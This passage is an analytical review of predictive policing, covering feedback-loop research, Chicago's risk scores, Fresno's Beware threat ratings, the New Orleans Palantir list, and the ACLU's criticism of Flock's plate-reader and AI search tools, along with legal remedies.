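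The best-known evidence for such a loop comes from Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) fed police records of drug crimes into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that forecast where crime would happen. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then simulated police finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As the simulation ran, the algorithm predicted that crime was increasingly concentrated in those places. But the 20% was an assumption, and PredPol replied in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it did not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively.

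Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that a feedback loop can run away. In their model, an urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. If the urn holds r red and b black balls, and the chance of finding a crime on a visit is p in the red neighbourhood and q in the black one, the chance that the next ball added is red is rp/(rp + bq). Recorded crime therefore depends on where police have already been as well as on how much crime there is.

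If the two crime rates are equal, police never learn this, and the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and luck. If the rates are 10% and 11%, police eventually send almost every patrol to the second neighbourhood, though it has only about 52% of the crime. Including crimes that residents report weakens the effect but does not remove it. Ensign and colleagues also found a remedy: when updating the model, leave out more of the crimes police discover in places they visit often. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood, police would leave out 90% of the crimes they discover there. This worked in their simulations, but they assumed that both police discoveries and residents' reports reflected the true crime rate.

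In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no sign of added racial bias in a Los Angeles field trial. Officers received daily maps of places to patrol. Days were randomly assigned to either an algorithm or a police analyst, who chose the places, and officers did not know which had chosen them. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's (p = 0.70). Arrests in the targeted places were about twice as high on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm picked places with more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

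Brantingham and Mohler had a stake in the result because they co-founded PredPol, but random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss. The trial compared the algorithm with analysts who may have been biased themselves, so it can't show that either method was fair. It also focused on burglary and vehicle crime, which victims usually report, and did not test whether a feedback loop would develop over years of use.

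Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated predictive policing in Baltimore and compared it with the older practice of sending officers to past crime hot spots. Both produced feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases the loop sent too many police to white neighbourhoods. A loop can seemingly favour or burden different groups depending on the records it starts with, and going back to simpler methods does not seem to remove it.

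All of this evidence is about places, and nobody has run a comparable test on a list of people. Unlike a neighbourhood, a person can move away or age out of a high score. The loop Edwards described is a reasonable worry about Chicago's use of arrest records, but there is no direct evidence that it inflated the scores.

### Why the program ended

Neither police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5. By the time RAND's study of version 1.0 came out, police were already using version 5. Sheley complained that police answered every outside criticism by saying they no longer used the version being criticized. Stanley's doubts about whether police would test the program were therefore mostly justified for the version that scored nearly 400,000 people.

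The New York Times made a rough check of version 5 and found that over a third of people with a score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. But some of the scores already reflected shootings from earlier that year, so this was not a clean test of prediction. The 1,400 people with the highest scores accounted for less than 20% of the city's gun violence, although the police superintendent had said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of it.

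Police shut the program down on 1 November 2019, a month after their federal funding ended. They had spent years developing the models with $3.8 million in grants, but in January 2019 they still had no plan for maintaining them. When they told the Chicago Office of Inspector General in August that they intended to stop, they did not have a copy of the algorithm, which they would have needed to continue without the Illinois Institute of Technology.

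A police spokesman gave another reason in the Associated Press' *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, saying the department ended the program after RAND reviewed it in 2019. RAND thought that the model might be able to identify people at higher risk of being shot, but that its scores went out of date quickly and took too much work to update. The two explanations are compatible, since police had little reason to find new money for a tool that RAND considered unsuitable.

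Neither explanation includes the civil liberties objections, but they may still have mattered. Hollywood speculated that programs like Chicago's are rare partly because police risk appearing to punish people for things they haven't done. Police continued custom notifications after they stopped using the models, and people chosen by other means could still face the highest possible charges.

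## Stanley on Fresno, New Orleans and Flock, 2016 to 2025

By the time Chicago police shut down their program in 2019, Stanley had applied his criticisms to two other cities. Police in Fresno, California, were scoring people and addresses as emergency calls came in, and police in New Orleans had a list much like Chicago's. In 2025 he turned to Flock, a company whose cameras photograph passing cars and whose software can search the records for suspicious journeys.

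### Fresno's threat scores

The Fresno Police Department was one of the first in the country to use Beware, an Intrado program that rated people and addresses green, yellow or red. Walsh (2016), in *Some Police Now Analyze Your “Threat Score”*, reported that police used it to judge what to expect when they answered a call. The Chicago model used police records, but Beware also searched social media posts and billions of records from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. One version, Beware Caller, profiled 911 callers. Another, Beware Nearby, scored the addresses around a location, so people could get a score because a neighbour had called the police.

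*Eight Problems With Police “Threat Scores”* (Stanley, 2016) drew on an Intrado pamphlet that Stanley's colleagues at the ACLU of Northern California had obtained through a public records request. Three of the eight problems (secrecy, unproven effectiveness and bias) had already appeared in his post on Chicago. The other five were new or much more developed, mostly because Beware used commercial data and officers might act on a rating within minutes.

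Commercial data contain many mistakes. Stanley pointed to credit reports, which often confuse people with similar names, and to a Federal Trade Commission finding that data brokers' contracts include few provisions about accuracy. He thought brokers had little reason to improve, since beyond a certain point accuracy costs them more than it earns. Their usual customers can tolerate errors, since a shop with the wrong address only wastes a catalogue, but police with the wrong address may arrive expecting a violent man. Truthdig's *‘Threat-Score Software’* described how a tenant might get a high score because of a previous occupant.

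Stanley also doubted that software could understand what people write online, where most alarming language is sarcasm, boasting or quotation. That was a good objection to keyword searches in 2016, but it is weaker now that language models handle sarcasm much better. These models still can't correct for a record that has been matched to the wrong person.

His most serious charge was that a bad score could get someone killed. He argued that an officer who arrives frightened is quicker to use force and can later cite the score to show that the fear was reasonable. American courts judge force by what a reasonable officer would have done with the facts this officer had, so a red rating could help the officer in court. But Stanley cited no case in which a Beware score had led to violence. Walsh reported the police's position that officers never saw the score and that it only helped dispatchers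 guide the response.

That answer removes less of the danger than it seems to. A dispatcher who sees red can send more officers or tell them to be careful, and they will arrive on edge without seeing a colour. They will also know less about the reason for the warning, so they can't notice if it is really about a previous tenant. But police have always passed on warnings about addresses, and a correct one may save a life. Intrado told Truthdig that Beware gave responders commercially available, public information in the short time they had. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how often the ratings were right, which outsiders couldn't check because Intrado kept its method secret.

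Stanley thought police shouldn't use such data at all. He accepted that the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, doesn't protect public social media posts. But he wrote that if police score people partly on what they post, a timid person might keep quiet about a protest for fear of becoming a "yellow light". His evidence was a list of search terms for police monitoring of social media, which included #Blacklivesmatter and #wewantjustice. The list is a good reason to worry about how police monitor protest, but he did not show that Beware used it.

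He also predicted mission creep. Police would want more data to improve their crude scores, and would then find more uses for the scores, such as deciding where to send officers or scoring whole populations. Other agencies and private companies might get the scores, and employers might use them against union organisers. Some of this was already happening in Chicago, where the county sheriff had been receiving scores since 2015.

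Stanley concluded that police use of big data in general needed public debate and "total transparency", but that the risk scoring of individuals should have "no part in it". Fresno's police chief, Jerry Dyer, said he was working with Intrado to address the concerns.

### The New Orleans list

In February 2018 Type Investigations, working with The Verge, revealed that New Orleans police had been using software from the data-mining company Palantir since 2012. An analyst could enter a nickname, phone number or partial licence plate, and the software gathered records from separate police databases, including gang files, ballistics reports and jail phone calls. The analyst then looked for people with ties to known shooters or victims. Chicago's pilot used the same idea, but New Orleans considered more kinds of ties and had a person do the sorting.

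Analysts did this for every shooting victim from 2011 to 2013 and listed about 3,900 people at the highest risk of being involved in gun violence. Police disputed parts of the report but acknowledged a "risk assessment database" covering about 1% of the city's population. The database was probably the same list, since New Orleans has somewhat under 400,000 people and 1% of that is close to 3,900.

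Jeff Asher, who ran the analysis, told a Palantir conference in 2014, "We can identify 30-40% of shooting victims." That is the share of victims who were on the list, and the share of listed people who were shot must have been much lower. If even half of the 3,900 people listed had been shot, and they made up 40% of victims, the city would have had about 4,900 shooting victims, far more than it has in a year.

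In *New Orleans Program Offers Lessons In Pitfalls Of Predictive Policing*, Stanley (2018) was particularly worried about field interview cards, the New Orleans version of Chicago's contact cards. The police chief had made the number of cards a measure of officers' performance, and officers completed more than 70,000 in 2011 and 2012. Stanley thought the cards were bound to be racially biased, making the result "racism in, racism out", because police are much less likely to stop and question people for no reason in affluent white neighbourhoods.

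Stanley had no figures for New Orleans and relied on evidence about police stops in New York, Chicago and other cities. His inference is reasonable, but the effect on the list is harder to judge. The analysts started from shooting victims, and police stops don't determine who gets shot. But they used the cards to identify each victim's connections, so someone police often stopped with friends would seem to have more connections. Stanley added that using the cards to assess risk gave police another reason to keep filling them out, which can start a data feedback loop.

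### A council that did not know

Key members of the New Orleans city council had never heard of the arrangement. Palantir provided the software free, as philanthropy, so the deal bypassed the procurement process, where the council could have debated it. The council president, Jason Williams, told Type Investigations that he didn't necessarily oppose using data to help people at risk, but he wanted to know how police had used it. Defence lawyers didn't know about the partnership with Palantir either. In one gang case the government gave the defence more than 60,000 pages of evidence and, according to a source familiar with the trial, none of them mentioned it.

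Stanley admitted that the program was not really a secret. Palantir and city officials had sometimes talked about it, and he had heard a presentation on it at a "big data" conference. He argued that this strengthened his case. Busy council members don't follow specialist conferences, so they need a regular procedure that brings such programs to their attention.

### From job training to indictments

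In 2014, Stanley had asked whether being flagged would bring people help or harm. New Orleans police used the list to choose people for a program called CeaseFire, which promised both. Police threatened anyone who reoffended with prosecution to the fullest extent. People on probation or parole also had to attend "call-in" meetings, which offered job training, education and health services. The city held 10 of these meetings between October 2012 and November 2015, for 285 people, and then only one more, in March 2017. Prosecutors indicted 83 alleged gang members for racketeering in the 16 months to March 2014. Stanley described this as "a tiny, shriveled carrot and a big, brutal stick".

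His comparison can't show that punishment replaced help, because the 83 indictments came while the city was still holding the meetings regularly. Robert Goodman's testimony is better evidence of a shift. He worked for CeaseFire until 2016 and noticed a growing emphasis on punishment.

But Stanley was right that participants were offered little help. Type Investigations found that of the 308 people who attended meetings up to March 2017, 32 got jobs at some point through referrals, nine completed paid work experience and seven finished vocational training. Fifty later ended up in detention. Nicholas Corsaro of the University of Cincinnati, who worked on an evaluation of CeaseFire, found that homicides fell across the city when the program began, but did not fall significantly in the Central City neighbourhoods it targeted.

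### Palantir's denial

Courtney Bowman, a civil liberties engineer at Palantir, contacted the ACLU to dispute the press reports. Bowman told Stanley that the program had not collected social media in bulk and had never used "opaque algorithms, statistical models, machine learning, or AI." Police said a separate "gang scorecard" was only a spreadsheet that sorted names by the number of gun-related events, and that they hadn't used it.

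An email that Type Investigations obtained gives Bowman's account some support. In May 2016 a police analyst asked Palantir to help rank people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Bowman objected, much as Stanley might have, citing the criticism of Chicago's heat list and warning that an opaque score would replace human judgement with a "veneer of quantitative certainty".

Stanley replied that he was glad to hear of these limits but that they did not change his points. If people had misunderstood the program, he said, the fault lay with officials for not being open about it, and the risk database was "troubling enough". He was mostly right. Biased cards can skew an analyst's conclusions as well as an algorithm's output, and a council should know about a police list however police compile it. But if Bowman's account is accurate, the Palantir program, unlike Beware, did not score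 people, and Stanley was now also objecting to lists that people draw up by hand.

In March 2018, about two weeks after the story, the city said it was ending the partnership. The mayor's office explained that police no longer used the technology in their daily work. Stanley thought this "may speak louder" than anything the police might say about its benefits.

### Flock and suspicious journeys

Flock sells cameras that read licence plates, and most of its police customers share their records through a national database. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, objected to new tools Flock had announced that February. One of them, Multi-State Insights, alerts police when "suspect vehicles" turn up in several states, a pattern Flock linked to trafficking and organised retail theft. Another, Convoy Search, finds vehicles that often appear together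 on camera.

A detective normally starts with a crime and a plate number, then looks up where the car had been. Stanley disliked even this, because it requires a record of everyone's movements. He thought the new tools crossed another line because they generate suspicions instead of helping police investigate existing ones. The software searches everyone's journeys and picks out drivers whom police had no reason to suspect.

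Stanley asked whether anyone knew of a travel pattern typical of criminals that would not also catch far more innocent people. Such a pattern is hard to find. Suppose 100 out of a million cars are carrying drugs, and a pattern catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the rest. Police would then flag 90 smugglers and about 10,000 innocent drivers, so more than 99% of the flags would be wrong. Stanley also worried that an algorithm trained on past criminal records might treat living in a heavily policed neighbourhood as suspicious. Flock is a private company not covered by open records laws, so the public could not find out how its algorithms worked or how often they were wrong.

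Stanley may have read too much into the announcement. "Suspect vehicles" could mean vehicles that police already suspected, and an officer could use Convoy Search to find a known suspect's associates. In July 2025 he wrote that Flock was "apparently" analysing people's driving patterns. A month later he dropped the qualifier and wrote that Flock was scanning the movements of every vehicle in its data.

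### The 2026 reports on Flock's newer tool

Reports in August 2026 fit his reading much better. Wired journalists had reconstructed a Flock tool called OS Investigate from files they found through the company's login pages. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, 14 of the ready-made prompts needed no plate, name or physical description. An officer could enter a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the tool would return matching people or vehicles. One prompt flagged vehicles that had visited three or more shops in three days. The tool could then attach names, addresses and relatives to a plate. The files did not include the checks on Flock's servers, so there may have been safeguards the journalists couldn't see.

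Wired's report quoted Chad Marlow of the ACLU rather than Stanley. Marlow warned that officers' wording could lead the AI, because "Do you see any criminal patterns" and "Find me criminal patterns" would produce different results. Stanley told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the tool crossed a line from investigating suspicious people "to deciding who is suspicious" (Kresak, 2026, *This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate*).

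Flock did not dispute the features but said OS Investigate was still in development with a small group of police partners and might change before a wider release. Gizmodo's *Flock's new AI tool does much more than track license plates* also reported Flock's argument that the tool helps investigators work with information their agencies can already get. That doesn't answer Stanley's objection to searching the information for suspects when there is no crime to investigate. One officer in Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* was "slightly uncomfortable" with using OS Investigate to find witnesses but thought police needed every tool available.

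*From missing children to homicide suspects* (Roebuck, 2026) describes Flock's collection of more than 3,000 cases in which police used its technology to find suspects, vehicles and missing people. These cases are good reasons to want plate readers, but most presumably began with a known crime or a missing person, so they don't show that searching for suspicious patterns works.

### Drivers whom police stopped

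*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns “Suspicious”* (Stanley, 2026) describes the September 2025 stop of Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties on a road trip. An officer pulled her over, supposedly for staying in the left lane too long, and asked her to prove that she had been in New Orleans. She showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. The officer then said he was with the FBI and that her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". He had thought her honest answer was a lie because a gap in the camera data left his system with no record of her car in New Orleans.

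A Texas driver named Schott attracted attention by driving from Houston to Carrizo Springs and returning the next day. A deputy stopped him for drifting out of his lane, but dashcam footage showed he had not. Reason's *Mass surveillance is powering a new era of pretextual traffic stops* (2025) reported that officers kept him at the roadside for more than an hour while they searched his truck, and found nothing. He sued, and Gil's *Police Are Using AI to Pull Over Drivers for 'Suspicious' Behavior* (2026) reported that a federal jury sided with him in October 2026.

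Neither case clearly involved Flock. Stanley thought Knowles's stop might have been part of a Border Patrol program, and the alert about Schott came from a federal fusion center, an office where agencies share intelligence. Such searches sometimes find criminals. Carscoops, retelling a Forbes report, said that police in Westchester County, New York, analysed driving patterns, stopped David Zayas in 2022 and found crack cocaine, cash and a pistol.

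Knowing which outcome is typical would require the number of stops and the share in which police found something. Both are hard to count when police give drivers a false reason for the stop. Laperruque (2026) noted in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that the real reasons for the stops Stanley described came out only through drivers' questions and court proceedings.

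### Council approval or a ban

Stanley's main remedy in 2018 was Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), a model law promoted by the ACLU. It would prohibit police from acquiring or using surveillance technology without public input and the approval of elected representatives, who would also have to approve the police's rules for using it.

This is hard to reconcile with his 2016 verdict. Under CCOPS, a council could publish the algorithm, hold a hearing and vote for threat scores. If scoring individuals should have no part in policing, that vote would be wrong however open the process had been. The two positions are consistent if Stanley treats approval as a minimum requirement, and he did describe oversight, transparency and community support as necessary but not sufficient. But then CCOPS leads to the result he wants only if opponents of scoring win the vote. His verdict was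 about police, so it does not rule out a program like READI Chicago, which used risk predictions to offer men jobs and shared nothing with the police.

Stanley (2026), in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, wrote that the most protective step is to have no plate readers at all. He wrote that cities that use them anyway should refuse nationwide sharing and delete records within three minutes, or failing that within 48 hours, unless a plate matches a watch list. They should also ban tools that generate suspicion, in ordinances as well as in contracts. He preferred ordinances because companies can change their policies at any time. He thought Flock was the worst company for such tools and that Motorola also offered them, while Axon did not appear to.

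Flock announced safeguards that August, including a seven-day default for keeping data and a required case code for each search. In the ACLU's *Despite new updates, Flock's creepy cameras remain major civil liberties threat* (2026), Marlow wrote that the shorter period might be a step forward but doubted the codes would work. Officers had got past an earlier check by typing "hehehe" as their reason for a search.

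Laws can fail in a similar way. According to EPIC, a privacy group, New Orleans eventually restricted police surveillance after police admitted hiding their use of face recognition from the council for years. But Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, reported that officers had used live face recognition through Project NOLA, a private camera network with no police contract. Emails showed officers still sending it photos in November 2025, after the department had supposedly paused the arrangement. When a researcher complained, the department replied that this did not count as a "use" of face recognition. Stanley had no proof that the practice continued into 2026 but thought it reasonable to presume it did. The council considered a law endorsing Project NOLA and declined to pass it, but officers used the network anyway.

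Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. It allows AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. In the United States the limits are mostly local, such as a 2020 ordinance in Santa Cruz, California, that bans predictive policing software unless the city council approves it.
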